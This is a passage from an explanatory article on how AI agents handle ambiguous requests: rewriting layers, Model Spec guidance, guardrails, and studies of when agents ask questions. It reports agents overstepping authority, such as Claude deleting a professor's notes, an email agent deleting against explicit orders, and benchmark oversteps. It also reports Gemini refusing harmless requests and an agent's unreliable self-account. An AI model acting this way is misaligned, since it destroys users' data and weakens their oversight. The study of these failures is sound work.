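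Resolving ambiguities contributed the least. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points without that stage, compared with 1.8 without the structural stage and 2.5 without the language stage. This suggests that a rewriter can be useful without guessing what the user meant, though maths problems usually contain little ambiguity, so the result may differ elsewhere. Maths problems also have known answers. Qi and colleagues rewarded the rewriter only when the main model got the right answer, so a rewrite that changed the problem would usually have received no reward. This check isn't possible for an instruction like "clean up", which has no known answer.

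### Measuring drift separately from invention

A rewriter with access to the user's history can make two kinds of mistake that need to be measured separately. Ren and colleagues use *unsupported addition* for information in the rewrite that is in neither the query nor the user's history. They use *intent drift* for a change that the history supports but that doesn't match what the user wants now. If a rewriter changed "clean up" to "archive" because the manager's stored preferences included "never delete, always archive", the history would support the change, but it would still be intent drift if the manager wanted the phone numbers corrected.

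Their study compared rewriters on real WeChat searches. A judge model, which could also see what the user searched for next, decided whether each rewrite matched the user's need. In a sample of 500, it agreed with human reviewers 96.6% of the time. The first two columns in the table give percentages of the queries that needed rewriting, and the last gives the percentage of clear queries that the rewriter left unchanged.

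| Rewriter | Unsupported additions | Intent drift | Clear queries left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeFair (2 billion parameters) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8 | 4.2 | 54 |
| WeWrite (2 billion parameters) | 6.4 | 16.5 | 10 |
| AWHCP (8 billion parameters) | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13 |

Intent drift was roughly two to five times as common as unsupported additions for every rewriter in the study, so an operator who checks only for unsupported additions will miss most of the distortions. Even the best rewriters changed nearly half of the queries that needed no change. Gemini made the fewest distortions, but it correctly rewrote only 70% of the queries that needed rewriting, compared with 84% for WeFair.

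The training reward makes a large difference. Video services have an incentive to favour rewrites that lead people to watch something, even if it isn't what they were looking for. In its last stage of training, WeFair instead earns a reward only if its output exactly matches the user's next wording, or if it correctly leaves the query alone. In a test without WeFair's middle stage of training, overall accuracy was 70% with this strict reward and 46% when the researchers added a reward based on what users watched.

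WeFair also keeps the original query. The search system uses both versions to find videos and to rank them. In a ten-day trial, users reworded their searches 2.4% less often than with WeWrite, the previous system. Keeping both versions can't prevent every bad result, as the missing education account shows. Using both is also much easier in search, where the system can mix two sets of results, than for an agent that must either delete the accounts or keep them.

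### The Gemini images of February 2024

In February 2024, people asked Google's Gemini app for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and of America's founding fathers, and the pictures showed people of several races. On 22 February, Google paused the app's ability to generate images of people. Many journalists blamed a rewriting layer, but Google's explanation is less specific.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's account the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan also said that, separately, the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. The explanation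 doesn't mention rewriting prompts.

The evidence for prompt rewriting came from outside the explanation. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" into prompts, based on one user's claim to have made Gemini describe its own instructions and on the similarity to a method OpenAI used in 2022. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* treated the rewriting as fact and advertised an interview in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, would discuss why Gemini did it.

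In The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possible causes. Google might have been adding terms to prompts, or generating extra pictures and ranking those with darker-skinned people higher. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

A layer therefore probably added terms to users' prompts, but in its account Google confirmed only that it had tuned the feature. "Tuning" could mean training the model, writing instructions for a rewriter, or both, and Google didn't say how much each contributed. Raghavan attributes the unwanted refusals to the model's caution, so removing a rewriting layer might not have fixed them.

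The same rule can suit an open-ended request and distort a specific one. If someone asks for a person walking a dog, adding an ethnicity fills in a detail the user may be happy to leave open. In a request for a German soldier from 1943, the date and nationality already limit what a realistic picture can show. Ars Technica reported that Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, made a similar distinction that week, writing that Google would keep reflecting its global user base for open-ended prompts and would adjust the system for historical ones.

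The causes were easier to separate in DALL-E 3, because users could read the rewritten prompts. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reported a rule requiring the rewriter to specify each person's descent and gender. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a group of rich people", the rewrite began "A diverse group", but when they asked for "rich people", it didn't mention diversity. They also generated 20 pictures of "a successful person". The rewriter added details such as a tailored suit and a modern office, but none of the 20 rewrites mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. Every picture still showed someone who appeared to be a young white man, so that bias came from the image model.

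### How to audit a rewriting layer

An operator should audit its rewriting layer before launch, and again whenever it changes the rewriter, the rewriter's instructions or the main model. The audit has six steps:

1. Keep the original request, and pass it to the main model along with the rewrite. The record will also help if anyone later has to settle liability for the rewrite.
2. List the constraints in the original before looking at the rewrite. Include anything the user left open.
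3. Compare the two versions in both directions. Look for each original constraint in the rewrite, then trace each detail in the rewrite back to the user's words or to another known source.
4. Run both versions and compare what the agent does.
5. Show the rewrite to the user, with the changes marked.
6. Let the user edit the rewrite or go back to the original.

Without the second step, a comparison can miss a choice the rewriter made. If the list contains only "clean up the accounts", deletion may look like a fair paraphrase, but adding "method not specified" makes the word "delete" stand out. The next table shows the comparison for a version of the request in which the manager also asked the agent to leave any accounts that still owed money.

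| Item | Manager's request | Rewrite | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Clean up", method not specified | Permanently delete | Replaced term, and a shifted goal if the manager wanted the formatting corrected |
| Accounts | "Old", no cut-off given | No orders in 24 months | Added constraint, unless a company document supplies it |
| Exception | Leave accounts that owe money | Missing | Dropped constraint |
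| Deadline | Before Friday | By Thursday evening | No important change |

A language model can first compare each rewrite with the original request, but people should check a sample of its findings. WeChat's judge model had data on what users did next, which an office system may lack. The sample must be large enough to be informative: if reviewers find no distortions in 300 randomly chosen requests, the true rate is probably below 1%, but if they check only 30 and find none, it could still be almost 10%. Requests that could lead to a deletion or a payment are worth checking individually, because one bad rewrite can do more harm than many clumsy ones.

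To run both versions safely, the operator can give the agent tools that only read data and have it propose the first call that would change something. The agent might propose archiving the accounts or ask a question when given the manager's own words, but it would propose deleting 1,840 accounts when given the rewrite. Agents vary between runs, so the operator should run each version several times and check whether the results differ more between versions than within each one.

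The user has to see the rewrite before the agent acts on it. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for developers using DALL-E 3, the system includes the revised prompt in its response. That works for a picture, because the user can read the rewrite and try again, but with a deletion the user would see the rewrite too late to stop it.

Developers may also be able to turn rewriting off. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a setting that does this for image generation, where rewriting is on by default. The developer controls this setting, so users can turn rewriting off only if the developer gives them a way to.

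Some rules, such as a ban on pictures of public figures, shouldn't be optional for the user. The operator can put these rules in its instructions to the main model instead of adding them to the user's request. The main model can then tell the user's wishes apart from the operator's rules, and explain which rule prevented it from doing what the user asked.

The safest rewriting layer for an agent may be one that adds notes and leaves the request unchanged. For the manager's request, it could pass on the original sentence with a note that the company handbook defines an old account as one with no order for two years. A second note could list the three readings of "clean up" and say that the request doesn't show which is right. The main model would then have the definition, along with a warning that it still has to choose a reading or ask.

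## Letting the model choose an interpretation and act

There is a good case for letting a main model that receives the manager's own words choose an interpretation and start work without asking anyone. The model can look up facts that a preprocessor can't see and that the manager may have forgotten. Some gaps in the instructions are harmless, so asking about them would achieve nothing. People also delegate work to save attention, and a manager who has to approve every cut-off date gains little by delegating the account cleanup.

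However, people may not notice when the model guesses badly or just gets lucky. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user called Emily who asks her agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of promotions. Emily checks and finds she has lost nothing important. If she judged the agent only by the damage, she would conclude it had worked well, and it might do the same next month with emails she needed.

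The model may also favour whichever reading is easiest to carry out. Archiving 1,840 accounts could take a single call, while correcting their phone numbers means working out what is wrong with each one. A report of "Clean-up complete" would look like success in both cases. Zhang and colleagues list tempting shortcuts among the pressures that lead agents beyond their instructions, but they don't report a separate rate for them, so it's hard to know how often this happens.

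### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current edition on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a newsletter post comparing the new edition with the old one, quotes the passage most relevant here. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases the user didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides" what someone wants replaces the user's judgment with its own. The model can predict what a user would decide after more thought, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has made. An agent that is 80% sure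 the user meant "archive" has only predicted the user's decision.

Mowshowitz also summarises how OpenAI wants the model to handle unclear requests. The model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous question where it can. It should check with the user if they might regret the request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

Under these rules, the model's behaviour depends on the stakes. For a harmless question, one answer can easily cover two readings. An agent can't both archive and delete the same accounts, so it has to ask the user or find a safer alternative. If no user is available, only the safer alternative is left. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

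*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new edition has a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz, context shouldn't override the details of a request, and the model should work it in silently or naturally when possible. Using context silently is fine for a stored preference for short answers, but it works poorly when an agent chooses "archive" because of an old memory, since the manager can't correct an assumption they never see.

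OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. At either level, an operator whose agent can delete records shouldn't rely on the principle alone, because OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

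Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude as emphasising character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. The difference probably matters most to an operator who wants to test a model. The operator can fairly easily check from a log whether an agent asked a question or offered a safer alternative, but testing whether it has good judgment takes many more cases, including ones that no rule anticipated.

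### When the operator forbids questions

An operator that runs agents overnight may instruct them to finish without stopping for questions. This is reasonable if an agent that stopped would waste eight hours over a detail that it could have changed later. But the task is still ambiguous, and the agent can no longer ask what it means. An agent that takes the instruction to mean "finish no matter what" will delete the accounts if that seems the most likely interpretation.

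A better instruction would separate actions by whether the agent can undo them. One example is "Don't stop to ask about anything you can undo. Leave anything you can't undo, finish the rest, and list what you left at the top of your report." The agent can then archive accounts overnight, and the manager will find any proposed deletions in the report the next morning.

### A procedure for acting on a guess

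An agent that is going to act on its own reading can do so in five steps:

1. Look for the answer in the environment.
2. Prefer a reading that the agent can undo.
3. State the assumption where the user will see it.
4. Preview any destructive step.
5. Stop if no reading is safe.

For the manager's request, the agent would look for the answer in the handbook, the record of last year's clean-up and the documentation for its tools. It would find a definition of an old account (no order for two years), a precedent for archiving, and sixty inactive accounts that still owe money. It should stop searching when new files no longer help it choose between interpretations.

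Archiving is the obvious choice here because the agent can undo it, but the agent should check that the undo works. It can archive one account, restore it and compare the record with the original. If the restored account has lost its order history, or the customer has received an automatic goodbye email, the agent finds out after archiving one account instead of 1,840. It can also leave out the sixty accounts with debts, since archiving them later will be easy.

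The manager is more likely to notice a misunderstanding if the agent states the assumption it acted on. Suppose the manager wanted the phone numbers corrected, and the agent reports, "Clean-up complete: 1,840 accounts processed." The manager sees the word "complete" and moves on. A more useful report would be, "I archived 1,780 accounts with no orders in two years, as in last year's clean-up. I left 60 that owe money. I didn't delete anything or change any phone numbers or names. Reply 'restore' to undo this." This gives the manager a good chance of spotting the mistake, because it mentions phone numbers.

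To make a stated assumption useful, the agent should therefore say what it didn't do, as well as which reading it chose and how to reverse it. If it leaves out the rejected readings, the manager has to notice that something is missing, which is much harder. The agent can only list readings it has thought of, but even "I didn't edit the records themselves" would have been enough here.

The manager also has to see the message in time. Noting the assumption in a log file or the ninth paragraph of a report is close to silent disambiguation. The agent should put the assumption first, in the channel where the manager gave the instruction, and include only assumptions that could change what the manager wants. If the manager is unlikely to read the message before Friday, the agent should assume nobody will correct the guess, which in the earlier calculation was reason enough to ask.

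**Previewing destructive steps.** Suppose the agent instead finds the ticket in which former customers ask the company to delete their data. The instruction now most likely means deletion, which the agent can't undo, so it prepares the deletion and shows the manager what would happen. The preview should give the number of accounts, a few examples (including odd ones, such as a customer who has never ordered) and a warning that deletion is permanent.

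The deletion tool should generate this list, because the model's description may be wrong in the same way as its command. After the manager approves the list, the tool should delete exactly those accounts, because running the search again might pick up accounts the manager never saw.

Now suppose the operator has supplied no archive tool, the manager is on a plane, and the agent can change the database only by deleting accounts or overwriting phone numbers without a backup. No interpretation is safe to act on, so the agent should leave the database unchanged. It can still list the inactive accounts, mark those with badly formatted numbers and draft the corrections in a separate file, so that the manager's answer takes only minutes to carry out. The agent should also tell the manager that stopping might mean missing Friday's deadline.

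### The professor's lecture notes

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and his entire current syllabus. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story publicly as a warning about using AI for mundane tasks.

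The cause was more likely a mistake in carrying out a clear request than a misreading of it. "Renumber the pages" leaves some things open, such as whether the numbers restart with each lecture, but no plausible reading involves deleting a year of notes. A misreading is still possible, since the agent might have decided that renumbering meant creating new files and deleting the old ones. The agent's record of its commands would show which happened.

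The agent told Baude that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". An agent's apology is weak evidence of what went wrong, though this one sounds like it describes an execution error. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts a case from February in which Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and not to act until she said so, but it started deleting anyway.

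Yue's rule had apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory as it processed a large inbox. But when she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had broken it. Her question contained the rule, so the agent could have answered this way without remembering anything. Baude's agent may likewise have produced a fitting apology without any access to the cause.

Misunderstood tasks and execution errors need different safeguards, so the cause of an error matters for more than liability. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguished between the two. Its example of a misunderstood task was an assistant that deletes the files when told to "clean up my desktop". To prevent such errors, it said the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask questions where appropriate. For execution errors,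 the remedies included limiting side effects and staying within bounds.

Mowshowitz says the current edition classes both as failures that originate with the model, and he would have kept them separate. Baude's case supports him. If Claude had asked whether the numbering should restart with each lecture, the answer wouldn't have protected any files. Stating its assumption wouldn't have protected them either, because "I'm renumbering the pages" would have correctly described what it was trying to do.

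A preview generated by the tool might have worked, since a renumbering job shouldn't list any files for deletion. Working on a copy of the folder would have been safer still, and it wouldn't have needed Baude's attention. Dropbox happened to provide an undo here, but an operator shouldn't count on users having one.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, measured how often agents go beyond what the user has authorised. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and healthcare. Each task consists of an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that exceed it. In one task, the agent may read a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post there under the user's name.

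The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks. The tools didn't block the forbidden actions, but an agent could finish every task without them. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent took at least one forbidden action. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst.

These figures don't give the rate for everyday work, because the tasks recreate situations that had already led agents astray. But the study counts only forbidden actions listed in advance, so it may miss others.

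| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Asked the user before finishing (%) | Exceeded its authority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7 | 43.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 45.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1 | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8 | 30.0 | 23.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 had almost the same completion rate, but GLM 5.3 exceeded its authority about one and a half times as often. An operator who compared only completion rates would miss this difference. One trial per task isn't enough either. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination, agents finished within their authority in 75.7% of single runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases.

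More reasoning didn't help overall. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, though GPT-5.6 Sol improved and Claude Sonnet 5 got worse. Agents also weren't clearly more careful when overstepping would do direct harm. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would do such harm and 20.8% where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

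### Unclear limits and ignored ones

The 19.2% figure includes both limits that the agent could have misunderstood and limits that it ignored. Zhang and colleagues identify 14 kinds of pressure in their tasks. Two of them, an instruction with a vague scope ("old") and a phrase with more than one plausible reading ("clean up"), closely match the manager's request. Others include malicious instructions planted in a document. The study doesn't report a separate rate for each kind, so readers can't tell how many oversteps began with an ambiguous instruction.

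Individual cases are easier to sort. The first one in the table is Yue's, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Request | What the agent did | How clear was the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest emails to archive or delete, and don't act until told | Deleted emails | Clear, because the user stated it |
| Suggest emails to archive or delete | Archived and deleted some | Clear, because suggesting isn't doing |
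| Find a sales target or similar figure in the agent's workspace | Read a private finance file elsewhere | Clear, because the request named the place |
| Diagnose a programming error, using a forum | Posted the user's sensitive code there | Unstated, but easy to infer |
| Send a booking agent the dates of performances | Also sent the venues, cities and ticket tier | Unclear |

In the last case, a human reviewer thought the additional details went beyond the request, while the judge model treated them as harmless context. A clarifying question or a stated assumption could have settled the matter. Neither would have helped Yue, whose instruction already gave the answer. If a limit is clear, the operator can enforce it in software so that it holds even if the agent forgets it. For instance, the operator can give the agent read-only access to the inbox until the user approves the list.

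In the study, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. But of the 313 oversteps in runs where the agent asked a question at any point, 214 happened before the first question. The agent had asked a question before overstepping in only 99 of all 1,315 runs with an overstep.

That suggests asking earlier could prevent some oversteps, but it doesn't prove it, because agents may ask more on tasks where the limit is easier to notice. The simulated user also knew the limit every time and refused any forbidden action the agent mentioned, which a busy manager might not do.

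### Checking the action before it runs

A guardrail can catch some bad guesses without relying on the main model to detect its own mistake. ProvenanceGuard, built by She and colleagues, looks in the agent's context for evidence to justify each proposed tool call. It checks that the tool suits the task, that its parameters come from the context, and that the action follows from the only reading the context supports.

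The call to delete 1,840 of the manager's accounts would probably pass the first check, because deletion is one way of cleaning up, and it would pass the second if the two-year cut-off came from the handbook. It should fail the third, because archiving and correcting the formatting also fit the request. Baude's case would fail an earlier check, because nothing in a request to renumber pages supports deleting lecture notes. The same guardrail can therefore catch both a misreading and a badly executed step, provided it sees each command before it runs.

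She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with an ordinary judge model, running each on 11 models. On one safety benchmark, the average error rate for misaligned runs fell from 44.3% with the judge model to 2.1% with ProvenanceGuard. On WorkBench, a set of workplace tasks, it fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted only 13.0% of the successful WorkBench runs, compared with 31.2% for the judge model, so the improvement didn't come from blocking everything. But it still misjudged nearly one in five misaligned WorkBench runs, so an operator who installs it should also add an undo function to the deletion tool.

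## Asking the human: what to ask, when and how often

The agent has to ask the manager when it has no safe interpretation to act on or when a guardrail has stopped it. Answering takes the manager a few minutes, and the agent can easily waste that time by asking about something that doesn't affect the work or by asking after the damage is done.

### What makes a question useful

An agent should ask questions that the user can answer and whose answers would change what it does. Offering concrete options helps with both, because the options show the user what the agent might do, and picking an answer is easier than writing one.

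A poor question about the manager's request would be, "Could you clarify what you mean by cleaning up the old accounts?" The manager thinks the phrase is clear and might reply, "Just tidy them up." Another poor question is, "Should I filter on last_order_at or last_seen_at?" The options are names of database fields that the manager has probably never seen. If filtering on either field would select the same accounts, the answer also makes no difference.

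After searching the database, the agent could ask this instead:

> 1,840 customer accounts have had no orders in two years. Before Friday, should I archive them, delete them permanently, or keep them and correct the phone numbers and names? If none of these is what you need, what is the clean-up for? I won't archive or delete the 60 accounts that owe money unless you tell me to.

The options cover all three readings, and the word "permanently" shows the manager which one can't be undone. Asking what the clean-up is for gives the manager a chance to mention the new billing system.

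Yes/no questions are even quicker to answer, and they work well for one decision at a time. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 14 programmers, six of them professional engineers. Its assistant, Aporia, might ask whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. It shows the arguments for each answer and the relevant code, and the programmer can add a comment. Early testers felt overwhelmed by many questions at once and sat idle with too few, so Aporia shows five at a time.

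Each programmer did one task with Aporia and a similar one with Claude Code, using the same underlying model. They made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia. Afterwards, they described from memory how their software behaved. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. Nine of the 14 said the questions raised points they hadn't considered, though four found some questions irrelevant.

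When a preference is hard to put into words, people can choose between pictures instead. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) gave 128 people a design task, such as making a logo or a poster. Half wrote and revised their own prompts. The other half answered questions by choosing between sample images, and the system then wrote the prompt. The system chooses which feature to ask about by multiplying its uncertainty about the answer by how much the feature affects the picture, so it tends to skip details that are uncertain but trivial.

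People who answered questions rated how well the result matched what they had in mind at 21.8 out of 28, against 18.2 for those who wrote their own prompts. The two groups' workload ratings didn't differ significantly. The questions may not explain the whole difference in match ratings, since the system was probably also better at writing prompts than many of the participants. People who were asked questions rated only 53% of them as useful, and some wanted a way to skip one.

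Each question also had an "Other" option, which people used for fewer than 5% of their answers. The listed options may usually have been good enough, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra typing may have discouraged people from using it. Similarly, if an office agent leaves the right interpretation off its list, a busy manager may pick the nearest option instead of explaining.

### How long an answer stays useful

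*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how the value of an answer changes as the work goes on. The experiment used 84 tasks from LHAW with details missing and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though only one of the three benchmarks used all four models. The researchers sent the missing detail partway through the task, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", and the agents couldn't ask questions themselves.

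The message arrived after the model had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% as many actions as it needed with full instructions. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task with full instructions and without ever supplying the detail. They made three attempts per condition, for a total of over 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

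| Benchmark and missing detail | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
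| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

On MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as giving full instructions at the start. Clarifying it at 70% was no better than never clarifying it. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but the models used a different format unless told otherwise. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished the task in the wrong format.

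Answers about missing inputs, such as which database table to use, lost their value more slowly, because an agent can often find the right table by looking around. But the evidence that an answer still helps at the halfway point is weak. When the answer came 30% or 50% of the way through, the success rate was only 0.03 higher than with no clarification, a difference of about one of the 28 combinations of task and model.

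The proposed explanation is that an answer can't rescue work the agent has already committed to the wrong reading. As a formula:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(0) is the value of the answer at the start, V(t) is its value after *t* actions, and C(t) is the share of those actions that depended on the missing detail. Suppose knowing the right reading at the start would have saved the manager 60 minutes, and 7 of the agent's first 10 actions depended on the wrong one. The answer can now save at most 60 × (1 − 0.7) = 18 minutes. Searches that the agent needs under every reading don't count towards C(t), so it can run them before asking without reducing the answer's value.

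The bound also assumes that nobody can undo the committed actions. If the agent has archived the accounts and can restore them in one step, a late answer may be worth nearly as much as an early one.

That may be why late answers did better on SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent can rewrite its code. When the agent received the goal 90% of the way through, its success was still 0.71, compared with 0.46 when it never received the goal. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. However, the samples were small, and some of the coding tasks needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes delay look less harmful than it is.

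The researchers then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers had told all three in the prompt that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it, so the rates might be lower without that instruction.

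All the average times fall well after the 10% mark. But the sharp early drop for goals comes from MCP-Atlas, while the free sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where the timing of a goal answer made no clear difference. Asking more often didn't lead to more success either. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%, though the models differ in other ways too.

### Asking before the work or throughout it

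*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a coding agent should settle the requirements before it starts. Its 100 tasks are based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated client who has the full requirements. It succeeds at a task only if the finished software passes every test.

Normally, the agent asks all its questions first and then works alone. For two models, Li and colleagues also tried letting the agent alternate between asking and coding. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

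| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial request | 6 | 5 |
| Answers at any time during coding | 26 | 13 |
| Answers only before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

Asking first nearly doubled the success rate of one model and tripled that of the other. Agents allowed to ask at any time could also have asked everything at the start, but Li and colleagues suspect that they mixed up old assumptions with new answers. When questioned about the requirements afterwards, agents that had asked throughout scored 59 and 51 out of 100, compared with 72 and 73 for those that had asked first. The agents that asked throughout may also have put off important questions. These were the two cheapest of the nine models in the study, and a stronger model might keep better track of the requirements.

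The two studies agree that early answers are better and that, for coding, a late answer is better than none, since agents that asked throughout did better than agents with no client. In the timing study, the agent received one correct message without asking, so only the delay could hurt it. In SWE-Clar, the agent had to choose its questions and combine many answers, which is closer to real work but makes it harder to tell how much of the gap was due to timing.

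Neither study is a reason to stop taking questions once work begins. In the real conversations behind the Upwork tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. The agents also stopped asking too soon. They had no limit on questions, but got complete answers on only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

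An agent should therefore search first, then ask about the goal before changing anything. After that, it should ask only questions that arise from the work, such as the one about the version conflict in the Brotli example.

### How often agents ask in real use

Coding agents ask few questions in real sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that developers chose to log publicly. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user prompt and the agent's response. Users interrupted it in roughly 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

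More questions wouldn't have prevented all of those complaints, since many failures are ordinary bugs. The median turn also lasted only about 20 seconds, so correcting a wrong guess can be quicker than answering a question.

Anthropic's own figures, from February 2026, suggest that Claude Code asks more often when the work is harder. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The sample was 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a chart caption reposted by MarketNews. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* reports that Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gather diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%).

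Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find far fewer questions than Anthropic had reported. The developers they studied all worked on public code and had opted in to logging, so they may not be typical Claude Code users. Neither source reports how often the agent should have asked but didn't, which is the number an operator most needs.

Developers seem to want more check-ins than they get. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. 57% wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Developers who had corrected misunderstandings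 were more likely to want a pause for ambiguity than those who had not (66% compared with 40%).

A large minority didn't choose that pause, so one setting won't suit everyone. People may also ask for more check-ins in a survey than they would tolerate during a working day.

### When people approve without reading

When prompts are frequent, people learn to click through them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026. Most prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. Anthropic was also using the figure to justify asking less.

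On its blog, the software vendor Hyrax describes a test that gives more direct evidence. People blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

At those rates, a deletion prompt gives almost no protection. In the earlier ticket case, there is a 10% chance that the manager doesn't want the accounts deleted, and a wrong deletion takes 2,000 minutes to fix. If the manager missed 83% of unwanted deletions, asking and then obeying would have an expected loss of 3 + 0.10 × 0.83 × 2,000 = 169 minutes. After 50 prompts, with 95% missed, it would be 193 minutes. The expected loss is 200 minutes for deleting without asking and 9.2 minutes for archiving without asking. A manager would probably do better with their own accounts than testers did with unfamiliar commands, but they would have to miss less than about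 3% of unwanted deletions for asking to be better than archiving.

Developers who know the risks don't seem to review agents' actions more closely before approving them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. This included 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% of those who didn't. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action this way. If the manager approves a request without reading it, they still appear responsible for the decision.

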